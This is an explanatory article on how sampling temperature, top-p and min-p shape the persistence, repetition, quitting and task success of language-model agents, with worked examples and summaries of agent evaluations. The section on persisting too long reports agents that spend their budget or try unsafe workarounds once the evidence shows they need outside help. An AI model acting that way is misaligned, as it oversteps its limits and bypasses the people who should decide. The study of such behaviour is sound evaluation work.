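# How sampling temperature affects the persistence and task success of language-model agents

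## How temperature and nucleus sampling change what an agent does next

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and sampling temperature controls how randomly it chooses each one. At a low temperature, it almost always picks the token it rates most likely. Raising the temperature makes it pick less likely tokens more often. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, removes the least likely tokens before the model picks.

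Temperature and nucleus sampling come from research on text generation, where the worst outcome was a dull or incoherent paragraph. The stakes differ when the model works as an agent, with a surrounding program that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. An agent fixing a software bug may issue a hundred commands, and some of them will fail. After each failure, it can repeat the command, try another approach, or stop. Its persistence is its tendency to keep working toward the goal at these points instead of stopping.

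Evaluators often run models at temperature 0 because they expect repeatable results. Whether these runs measure persistence accurately is an open question. They could understate it if a little more randomness would have led the agent to another approach, or overstate it if the lack of randomness keeps the agent repeating an action that fails.

### From scores to a token

At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which can hold more than 100,000 entries. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With zᵢ for the score of token i and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

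pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution. The effect of other values is easiest to see in the odds between two tokens, because temperature raises those odds to the power 1/T. Halving T squares them: a token that was twice as likely as its rival becomes four times as likely. Doubling T takes the square root. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature.

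At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats "temperature 0" as greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that sampling from the full distribution of the language model GPT-2 produced incoherent text. It attributed this to the distribution's tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together are sampled too often. A truncation rule cuts off this tail. The simplest one, top-k, keeps the k most likely tokens. But k stays fixed while the model's certainty varies, so a k small enough to exclude bad tokens when only one fits will discard good ones when dozens would fit.

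Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p as the remedy. The rule sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest candidate set whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95. It then divides each of these probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and draws the next token from the set. The set is small when a few tokens hold most of the probability and large when the probability is spread over many.

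A later rule, min-p, described in *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction, commonly 0.05 or 0.1, of the top token's probability. In the paper's example, a sentence about rainbows calls for the word "light", to which the model gives a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3. At the higher temperature, top-p raises this only to 38.2% because it still keeps a long list of poor alternatives, while min-p keeps just "light" and "sunlight" and raises "light" to 80.9%.

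### A worked example

Suppose an agent has just run a test that failed, and it has three possible next actions: run the same test again (probability 0.6), open another file (0.3), or stop working (0.1). These numbers are invented, and each action is assumed to be a single token. The sampler applies temperature first, then top-p with p = 0.9.

| Temperature | Run test again | Open another file | Stop | Top-p 0.9 keeps | Probabilities after top-p |
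|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | first two | 0.80 / 0.20 / 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | first two | 0.67 / 0.33 / 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | all three | 0.47 / 0.33 / 0.19 |

At T = 1, the first two actions have a combined probability of exactly 0.9, which just meets the top-p threshold. An agent with this common setting would therefore never stop at this point, although stopping has a probability of 0.1. At T = 2, it would stop almost one time in five. When T is below about 0.31, running the test again has a probability above 0.9, so top-p removes every other action and the agent behaves as it would under greedy decoding, although its temperature is not 0.

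Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token at each step even more likely, whether that token begins a retry, a new idea or a decision to give up. It therefore doesn't favour persistence in itself. If stopping had been the action with probability 0.6, lowering T to 0.5 would have raised that probability to 0.78.

The table also depends on whether the software applies temperature or truncation first. If it truncates first, it picks the candidate set from the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which removes stopping. Raising T to 2 afterwards only changes the probabilities of the two remaining actions, to 0.59 and 0.41. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three widely used software packages for running models (HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang) apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp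 truncates first. Two experiments that both report "T = 2, top-p 0.9" can therefore give the same model different sets of available actions. With a real vocabulary, the difference is far larger than one action in three, since Roush and colleagues measured top-p candidate sets that grew from a handful of tokens to tens of thousands.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program around it. The model reads its context, which at the start holds the instructions and the task, and writes a response that usually contains some reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the context. The model then reads the longer context and writes its next response, and so on until the agent stops or runs out of budget. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the resulting trajectory as a chain

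C₁, G₁, R₁, G₂, R₂, …, G_K, R_K

in which C₁ is the initial context, each G is a piece of text from the model and each R is the environment's reply. In the scaffolds they studied nothing ever leaves this record, so every token the model writes becomes part of the input for every later token. A different word can lead to a different command, which brings back different output, which the model then has to deal with.

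Their clearest case comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues in which automated tests determine whether the agent has succeeded. Two runs of the open model Qwen3-32B worked on the same issue in Django, a web framework, both at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued with a phrase about searching for a particular class and the other with a phrase about checking the source code. The first run then searched a single file, while the second searched a whole directory. The first inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax, and failed. The second found the right place and solved the issue. This pair shows that a successful run and a failed one can first diverge at a choice of wording that looks trivial. It cannot show how often a single word decides the result, and the two runs had many later chances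 to diverge further.

Small error rates also add up over long runs. A shell command has to be exact, and Roush and colleagues point out that one malformed command can end an episode. If each step has a 1% risk of such an error and every error ends the episode, the chance of surviving n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 8% for 250. These figures are too pessimistic for most scaffolds, because the agent recovers from many real errors by reading the error message and correcting the command. But the errors stay in the context, and Roush and colleagues suspect that each one pushes the model further from the kind of text it handles well.

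The same arithmetic applies to quitting. If an agent meets ten setbacks, and at each one has the stopping probability from the worked example without truncation, it is still working after the tenth in 80% of runs at T = 0.5, 35% at T = 1 and 12% at T = 2. A modest change in one token's probability therefore produces a large change in measured persistence. In a real run the odds would change after every failure, so the sizes of these effects are only illustrative.

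### Why temperature 0 does not give identical runs

The two Django runs produced different outputs from the same input, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw and should in principle always give the same result. The difference comes from the arithmetic used to compute the scores.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Computing a single token takes an enormous number of additions. Changing their order can slightly shift the scores of the candidate tokens, and when two are almost tied, that can change which one scores highest.

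Researchers disagree about why the order changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor. Thinking Machines rejects that explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. It attributes the change to batching instead. A server processes requests from many users together and adds numbers in an order that suits the batch size. That size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control.

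A recent test supports the batching account. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same sequences twice individually and once in a batch of 32, using 16-bit numbers. The two individual runs agreed at every step. In the batch, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores lay within 0.05 of each other. With 32-bit numbers, no token changed. Batching is not the only source of variation. Yuan and colleagues also varied the type and number of processors, and show a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration, but 46.64% and 46.65% under another, reversing their order.

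Even rare changes in the chosen token are enough to make two runs diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same requests first one at a time and then under a changing load. The two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they had almost nothing in common position by position. An agent writes far more than a few hundred tokens and also depends on tools whose output or timing may vary. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the success rates of coding agents still differed from run to run at temperature 0.

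This variation is a poor substitute for sampling. In the worked example, the second action has half the probability of the first, so their scores differ by 0.69. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty recorded 6,720 steps with gaps between 0.5 and 1, and none flipped. An evaluator who repeats a temperature-0 run ten times will therefore see some variety, but it comes from near-ties and their consequences. An alternative with a probability of 30% may never be chosen at the step where it was available.

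### Success over one run and over several

Because outcomes vary, a single run per task says little about an agent. Three measures describe what happens over repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are

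pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Take a task that an agent solved in 4 of 10 attempts. Its pass@1 is 0.40. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts. Twenty of these picks contain only failures and four contain only successes, so pass@3 is 0.83 and pass^3 is 0.03.

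The gaps are wide in practice. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further as a coding agent, ten times on each of the 500 issues at temperature 1. In one of their two scaffolds, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. All three would be equal if the agent behaved identically on every run.

Pass@k does not measure persistence, even though it rewards repeated attempts, because each of the k attempts begins with a clean context and no memory of the others. An agent that meets a setback in the middle of a run has the failed command, the error message and its own earlier reasoning in its context, and it may decide to stop. If a change in temperature raises pass@k, the attempts have become more varied or more often successful, but only an examination of the trajectories can show whether the agent has become more likely to keep going after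 a failure.

### Temperature acts on tokens, not on plans

The worked example treated each action as one token, but real actions are many tokens long, and the single-token formula does not carry over to them. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) illustrates this with a model that chooses "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" with probability 0.3 each and gives an irrelevant answer with probability 0.1. Lowering the temperature over whole actions would make the irrelevant answer less likely and keep the other three equally likely. Lowering it for each token instead favors the two actions that share the first word "tap". The first token is "tap" with probability 0.6, "close" with 0.3 and something irrelevant with 0.1, and at T = 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The two tapping actions then have about 0.39 each, and "close door" has 0.20. As T approaches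 0, the probability of "close door" also approaches 0, even though it was originally as likely as either tapping action.

The reason is that temperature sampling rescales the probabilities afresh at every token. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, a text x with probability p(x) at T = 1 has the probability

p(x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

at temperature T, where each Z is the sum that rescales one step and depends on the words before it. Sharpening the choice between whole texts would require a single constant in place of that product. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two procedures differ and describe the difference in terms of what can follow a token. Lowering the temperature favours a token with many moderately likely continuations, because it adds up their probabilities before raising the total to a power.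 Sharpening whole texts raises each continuation to the power first, and so favours a token with a few very likely ones.

Lowering the temperature can make an agent less likely to follow its most probable plan, because temperature acts on tokens and the same plan can be worded in many ways. Suppose that at T = 1, after a setback, a model continues with probability 0.6 and quits with probability 0.4, and that quitting always begins with the same token. Halving T to 0.5 squares each token's probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If continuing also always begins with one token, the chance of continuing rises from 60% to 69%. But if continuing can begin with any of six tokens, each with probability 0.1, squaring gives 0.01 for each of the six and 0.16 for quitting, and the chance of continuing falls to 27%. Greedy decoding would then quit every time, even though the model was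 more likely to continue at T = 1.

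## How persistence after a setback is measured

A log of an agent's run can show that the agent did not quit after a setback, that it repeated itself, that it changed its approach, or that it recovered and reached the goal. Only not quitting is persistence in the strict sense. Repetition and changes of approach are things the agent does while it continues, and recovery is whether they work. A change in temperature can affect one of these four without affecting the others, so a finding about "persistence" means little unless it is clear which one was measured.

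### One log, four scores

In this invented log, an agent has to make a program's tests pass, and it can end the run whenever it likes.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Fail: a package is missing |
| 2 | Install the package | Fails: no network |
| 3 | Install the package | Fails: no network |
| 4 | Install the package | Fails: no network |
| 5 | Search the disk for a copy | None found |
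| 6 | Install the package | Fails: no network |
| 7 | Rewrite the code to avoid the package | Saved |
| 8 | Run the tests | Fail: one wrong output |
| 9 | Run the tests | Fail: one wrong output |
| 10 | Stop and report failure | Run ends |

The agent meets a setback at every step except 7 and 10, for a total of eight. It carries on after seven of them, so its score for not quitting is 88%. Of the eight actions that follow the first setback (steps 2 to 9), five repeat an action that had already failed, so the repetition score is 63%. Two of the eight (steps 5 and 7), or 25%, switch to an untried approach. The agent never makes the tests pass, so its recovery score is zero.

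Even a single meaning of persistence can be measured in more than one way. An evaluator who checks only whether the run ended in quitting will record this agent as a quitter, even though it continued seven times. Similarly, a program that compares commands will count both step 8 and step 9 as repetition. Both steps use the same command as step 1, but the code had changed before step 8, so running the tests again was sensible, whereas nothing had changed between steps 8 and 9.

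### Two models with a tool for giving up

Safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission measured several of these behaviours in a joint exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two open models, labelled only E and F, on two benchmarks of security puzzles, Cybench (40 hard tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones). The standard runs used T = 0.7, ten attempts per task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The agents could run shell commands and Python code. They could also quit by calling a "give_up" tool, so quitting appeared in the log as an explicit action.

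| Measure | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the task (share of failed runs) | under 10% | about 40% |
| Made the same call three or more times running (share of all runs) | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Restated the same reasoning (share of all runs) | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Ran out of tokens (share of failed Cybench runs) | about 81% | 19% |

Abandonment here means the agent called the tool or wrote that it could not go on. Repetition means calling the same tool with identical arguments on at least three consecutive turns. For "stagnant reasoning", the testers compared the text of consecutive reasoning steps and flagged a run when the overlap exceeded 75%.

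Model E is far more persistent than Model F if persistence is measured by not quitting, and Seah and colleagues describe it as more committed to finishing its tasks. But Model E usually used its whole token budget on the Cybench tasks it failed, and doubling the budget to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. The testers concluded that it was using the tokens unproductively. Model E solved somewhat more puzzles than Model F, but the two models differ in too many ways to conclude that not quitting helped.

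The rows of the table also come from different conditions. The abandonment rates appear to come from a comparison of prompts at T = 1, while the repetition figures come from the standard runs at 0.7. The models also had different truncation rules, with Model E sampling from its full distribution and Model F using top-p 0.95 and a limit of 64 tokens. Some of the difference between the models could therefore come from their sampling settings.

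Different measures can classify the same turns as persistence or quitting, as one of Model E's runs shows. At turn 71, the agent wrote that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls, and it wrote out a call to the give-up tool. The run continued, and at turn 72 the agent repeated the statement and the call. A count of steps would score these turns as persistence, although the agent was trying to stop. The testers' measure of stagnant reasoning flagged them, and a measure based on what the agent wrote would score them as quitting. If such loops were common, part of Model E's apparent persistence would be failed attempts to quit. Model F's transcripts contain similar lines, including one in which it announced that it was giving up "again".

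The opposite mismatch occurs when an agent recognises that its efforts are useless but carries on. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found this in tool-using agents built on small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In their reasoning, the agents correctly judged results to be useless, but they rarely stopped querying because of it. The paper recommends measuring the judgment and the stopping separately. It also proposes testing whether agents at the same step number stop more often after a longer run of results they judged useless. If the step number weren't held fixed, an agent that always stops after ten queries would look as if it were responding to the evidence.

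Some of the quitting in the joint exercise may have been reasonable. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file or a service error, in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. In one task, an incorrect file name in the instructions caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues note that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways. Even so, an abandonment rate that ignores such faults doesn't show whether an agent stopped because a tool was broken or because the problem was hard.

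### Why exact matching favours high temperatures

Counting identical commands makes an agent seem more repetitive at lower temperatures, even when its behavior is the same, because its wording varies less. Suppose an agent tries the same fix three times, using a command of 20 tokens. At T = 1, each token has a probability of 0.95, and a harmless alternative, such as a different kind of quotation mark, has a probability of 0.05. If the three attempts are independent, the commands are identical 5% of the time at T = 1 and 85% of the time at T = 0.5. Models tend to copy their earlier text, which would raise both figures.

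The same problem affects measures of changing approach. Seah and colleagues counted the distinct commands in each run as a sign of varied approaches, and subtracted that number from the total to estimate unproductive search. The count of distinct commands rose with temperature for Model E. That rise could include both new ideas and new spellings of old ones, which the count does not distinguish. Seah and colleagues describe the count as an incomplete measure of an agent's intentions. A better measure would group commands by what they attempt, as in the invented log, where searching the disk and rewriting the code count as two approaches. But a person or another model would have to judge each command's purpose, which would introduce other errors.

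### Effort compared with ability

An agent may stop early because it lacks the skill to do more. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove this confusion by comparing each model's performance with what its own abilities would allow. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

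GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

where R is the average score on the task. R_random comes from an agent that acts at random, and R_capable is an estimate of what the model would score if it used its abilities fully. A weak model can therefore reach 1 by doing its best.

In one task, the agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so a careful agent measures every block several times. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers that an agent with that accuracy would build. Two random blocks average 15 cm in total. If the simulated towers averaged 17 cm and the model's actual towers averaged 16.5 cm, the model would have achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain,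 for a score of 0.75.

Most of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. The run shows a lack of effort but involved no setback, so it is only indirect evidence about persistence.

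The falling-tower task from Everitt and colleagues comes closer to measuring persistence after a setback. The agent builds a tower from 15 blocks, the tower collapses when it reaches a set height, and the agent can rebuild it or give up. The score is the average height achieved, which ranked the models in roughly the same order as the main goal-directedness measure, except for the Gemini models. The task includes a clear setback and a real option to stop, which most benchmarks lack. But the height of the rebuilt tower also depends on how well the agent stacks blocks, so the share of runs in which it starts rebuilding would be a cleaner measure of persistence.

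The researchers also used the number of measurements in the height-estimation task as a sign of effort, since each new measurement adds less information than the last and the agent can stop at any time. Weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and requested the same measurement repeatedly. One such run can distort the mean, so the researchers reported medians for this task. For example, if five runs take 4, 5, 5, 6 and 100 measurements, the mean is 24 and the median is 5. Across the experiments, they also excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100.

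Reporting the median and excluding loops both make sense for measuring deliberate effort, but they could hide the effect of temperature. If one temperature produced more loops than another, the median would barely change, and the exclusion rule would remove the loops from the data. A study of persistence therefore needs to report how many runs looped at each temperature as well as the median.

### Entropy and distance from the best policy

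Other measures look at how an agent's choices are distributed over repeated runs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, placed the open model GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes, where it moved one square at a time towards a goal. They ran it ten times on each grid at T = 0.7 with top-p 0.95 and counted how often it chose each direction in each square. From these counts they calculated two quantities. Policy entropy measures how widely the choices are spread:

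H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy of the agent's choices is 0 when the agent always makes the same move and 2 bits when it chooses all four directions equally often. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the agent's choices are from those of an optimal policy. It ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap. Both quantities rose as the grids became larger and had more walls, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the policy was more uncertain and further from optimal.

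Temperature directly changes both quantities because it changes the probabilities used to calculate them. Both cases in the table assume a square with one best move, where the agent chooses between that move and a single wrong one. At T = 1, the agent picks the best move with probability 0.8 in one case and 0.2 in the other. As before, each move is a single token.

| Temperature | Entropy (either case) | Distance if the best move is favoured | Distance if the wrong move is favoured |
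|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy of the agent's choices, whether the agent is heading towards the goal or away from it. It also brings the agent closer to the optimal policy if the agent already favours the right move, and takes it further away if not. A study comparing two temperatures on these measures would therefore find a difference even if the model's scores for the moves were identical at both.

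The real effect is more complicated because GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it moves, and temperature affects every token of that reasoning. By the time the model outputs a direction, that direction's probability is close to 1, so Arghal and colleagues counted moves instead of using token probabilities. But counting always gives an entropy of 0 for a square that the agent visits only once, however uncertain the choice was.

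These measures also leave out quitting, since the agent's only actions are the four moves. The nearest equivalent to pointless persistence is walking back and forth between squares, which the researchers limited by ending each run at one and a half times the length of the shortest path. The prompt shows the agent's current position but not its earlier moves, so under greedy decoding an agent that returned to a square would normally make the same move again and never leave the cycle. Its entropy would be 0, the same as for an agent that walks straight to the goal.

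### Persisting too long

Continuing is a mistake when the evidence shows that it cannot work. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes two problems. "Premature handoff" is stopping before gathering enough evidence or trying to recover. "Over-persistence" is spending the budget or trying unsafe workarounds after the evidence shows that the agent needs outside help. An agent that gives up at the first error and one that runs out of budget both fail the task, and neither the result nor the number of steps shows which agent judged the situation better.

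The study therefore designs each fault so that the correct response is known in advance. Some faults are temporary, such as a command that fails once and then works, and the agent should retry. Others are lasting, such as a read-only disk, and the agent should check its options and then report the problem. For each run, the researchers mark the point at which the agent has enough evidence and look at what it does afterwards. Three more attempts would count as good persistence under a temporary fault and as over-persistence under a lasting one. In the invented log, the classification would depend on whether the network could come back.

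Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) measured excessive persistence in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They adapted a game in which the player fills fishing nets, each with one kind of animal. On every turn, the game offers different amounts of crab, octopus and fish. Choosing the same animal again adds to the net, but switching to another empties it first. The offers sometimes change suddenly, making it better to switch despite the lost progress.

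Their persistence index is the indifference point, which is how much better switching has to be before the player is as likely to switch as to stay. A model that searches ahead through possible futures calculates how much better switching is. A perfect player has an index of 0. A positive value means the player stays too long, and a negative one means it switches too early.

| Player | Persistence index | Nets filled |
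|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur (trained on psychology experiments) | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not in the table because it abandoned a goal in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each, which made its index effectively infinite. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse replacement goals when it switched. Here too, persistence close to the human level does not guarantee human-level success.

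The researchers reran a different task, their main one, at temperature 0 with the four models whose temperature they could change. On each turn of this task, the agent chooses one of six potions, guesses its recipe and learns whether the guess was right. The temperature change affected the four models unequally.

| Model | Chose the same potion again, T = 1 | T = 0 | Correct recipes, T = 1 | T = 0 |
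|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 61% | 70% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 97% | 7% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 97% | 68% | 48% |
| Centaur | 35% | 99% | 26% | 56% |

All four models repeated their goal more often at temperature 0, though for three of them the change was small. Choosing the same potion again is not always persistence after a setback, because an agent may keep brewing one it has already mastered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the clearest persistence after failure. At both temperatures, it was almost always wrong and almost always chose the same potion again. Centaur changed most. Its average success doubled, but in some runs it found a recipe and kept using it, while in the rest it hardly ever succeeded. Molinaro and colleagues did not repeat the fishing game at temperature 0, so the effect of temperature on the persistence index is unknown.

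Psychologists study a related human tendency, escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing project because they have already invested in it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test of this tendency. The model played an executive who funds one of two company divisions, sees the results, and then divides another $20 million between them. It gave its first choice an average of $4.65 million after poor results and $14.41 million after good ones. When it instead advised a human-like vice president, it never supported putting more money into the same division after poor results.

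Changing the social setting reversed this. When two copies of the model discussed the decision, they escalated in 46.2% of cases if one decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% if they were peers. These rates need confirmation because the paper lists average shares of 0.462 and 0.992 for the two groups but 0.487 for both combined, which should be about 0.73. In another study, the prompt described an executive whose reputation, stock options and career depended on the failing division. The model then gave that division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget. Because the prompt gave strong reasons to protect the division, this result may reflect role-playing more than a general tendency to persist. All of these tests record a choice about money in a story, and none includes a failed action that the agent could repeat or work around.

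In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120B for the sunk-cost effect, in which past spending makes people more likely to continue a project. The size of the effect is the difference in continuation rate with and without past spending, and it is about 0.35 in people. The model showed no such effect. Bose ran every test at a temperature of 0.7, so the result covers only that setting.

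The difference between two continuation rates still depends on temperature. Suppose a model chooses with a single token, and at T = 1 it continues with probability 0.9 after heavy spending and 0.7 otherwise. The sunk-cost effect is then 0.2. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.84, and the effect shrinks to 0.14. Under greedy decoding the model always continues in both conditions, so the effect disappears. If the probabilities at T = 1 had been 0.6 and 0.4, the effect would also have been 0.2, but greedy decoding would have raised it to 1.

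## The case that low-temperature runs understate goal pursuit

After a setback, an agent's first idea may be wrong and its second right, but under greedy decoding the agent acts only on the first. If the failure hardly changes the model's context, the same idea is still the most likely at the next step, and the agent repeats it until the budget runs out. The evaluator records a failed run, although a little randomness would have let the agent reach its goal. On this view, a test at temperature 0 mostly measures the quality of an agent's first guess and understates how well the agent pursues a goal when that guess fails.

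At least one benchmark designer has acted on this concern. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, analysed 900 runs of three open models on KAMI, a benchmark of tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. In one task, the agent must create two files in a directory that does not exist yet, which the instructions do not mention. An agent that assumes the directory exists gets an error message and has to recover. Roig set the temperature to 0.4 for every model, below the usual default of 0.7, to reduce randomness without harming an agent's ability to explore other paths after a failure. The study did not test this design judgement, because every KAMI run used the same temperature and Roig left the comparison of temperatures to later work.

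### What randomness adds after one setback

The worked example with three actions shows how large the effect could be. After a failed test, the agent can run the test again (probability 0.6), open another file (0.3) or stop (0.1). Suppose that opening the other file solves the problem and nothing else does. Greedy decoding runs the test again every time and never recovers. At T = 1, each try has a 0.3 chance of success, so the chance that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is

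1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.83

At T = 0.5, the probability of opening the file falls to 0.20, and five tries succeed 66% of the time.

These two figures count stopping as one more failed attempt, as if the evaluator restarted the agent from the same point five times. Within a single run, the agent can't continue after it stops, so it recovers only if it opens the file first. The table compares the two cases, without truncation.

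| Temperature | Five separate tries | One run of up to 5 turns | One run of up to 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 14% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 64% | 90% |
| 1 | 83% | 69% | 75% |
| 2 | 87% | 62% | 63% |

In a long run, the agent does better at T = 0.5 than at T = 1. Given enough turns, it will eventually either open the file or stop, and opening the file is three times as likely as stopping at T = 1 and nine times as likely at T = 0.5. The argument is therefore much stronger against temperature 0 than against low temperatures in general. But a truncation rule can remove the difference between temperature 0 and other low temperatures. With top-p 0.9, the agent at T = 0.2 would also behave greedily and never recover.

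The calculation also depends on the right action having a reasonable probability. If it were 0.001 instead of 0.3, five separate tries at T = 1 would succeed 0.5% of the time and fifty tries 5%. Failed tries must also do no lasting damage, which is true of rerunning a test but not of deleting a file. Finally, the probabilities must stay the same after each failure, which experiments have tested.

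### How much a failure changes the next choice

Most scaffolds add the failed command and the error message to the context, so a greedy agent has new input and may choose differently without any randomness. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested how much this matters by deleting the record of each failure. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on 24 tasks in a simulated office, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task.

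| | Failures kept in the context | Failures deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Failed actions that exactly copied an earlier failed action | 31% | 80% |
| Runs that used up their steps and repeated an action | 29% | 67% |
| Tasks solved | 42% | 33% |

When the context is unchanged, the greedy agent repeats failed actions clearly more often, as the argument predicts. The difference in tasks solved is too small to be reliable with 24 tasks. Gumaan attributes the increase in repetition to deterministic decoding and expects sampling to supply the missing variation, but ran no sampled agents. When the failures stayed in the context, most failed actions were not copies of earlier ones, although this count includes the first failure in each run, which cannot be a copy. The premise that the context "hardly changes" is therefore only partly true of an ordinary scaffold.

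Keeping the failures also breaks the assumption that tries are independent. Across six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, Gumaan compared the probability of a failing call with that of three alternatives. The failing call's average share of the four calls' combined probability was 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 after the scaffold had recorded the failure. A sampled agent would also become more likely to repeat a failed call. If each recorded failure doubled the odds of running the test again in the worked example, the chance of recovery within a five-turn run at T = 1 would fall from 69% to 49%, which is still far better than never recovering. The effect may also be weaker in the much larger models that most developers use for agents, since it was milder in the larger model of each family.

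Agents that sample can still get stuck. In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on diffusion language models, which fill in many missing tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. At temperatures from 0.8 to 1.0, agents in text-based households, laboratories and adventure games kept repeating an action long after it had failed. When the researchers sampled again at a point where an agent was stuck, the candidates included plausible alternatives, but the model still favoured the failed action. Models that write one token at a time may respond differently.

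### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues provide much more data, but on task success rather than retries. They tested the open models Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (the coding agent built from Qwen3-32B) and Devstral-2 (a coding model from Mistral with 123 billion parameters). They ran each model in two scaffolds on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, ten times per issue with greedy decoding and ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend. This produced 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls. One scaffold, nano-agent, was their own minimal program and allowed 500 tool calls per run. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features and allowed 100, and DeepSWE-preview's developers had used it in training.

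| Model | Scaffold | Recommended T | Solved at that T | Solved at T = 0 | Change at T = 0 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 20.4% | −11.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 19.2% | −15.2 |
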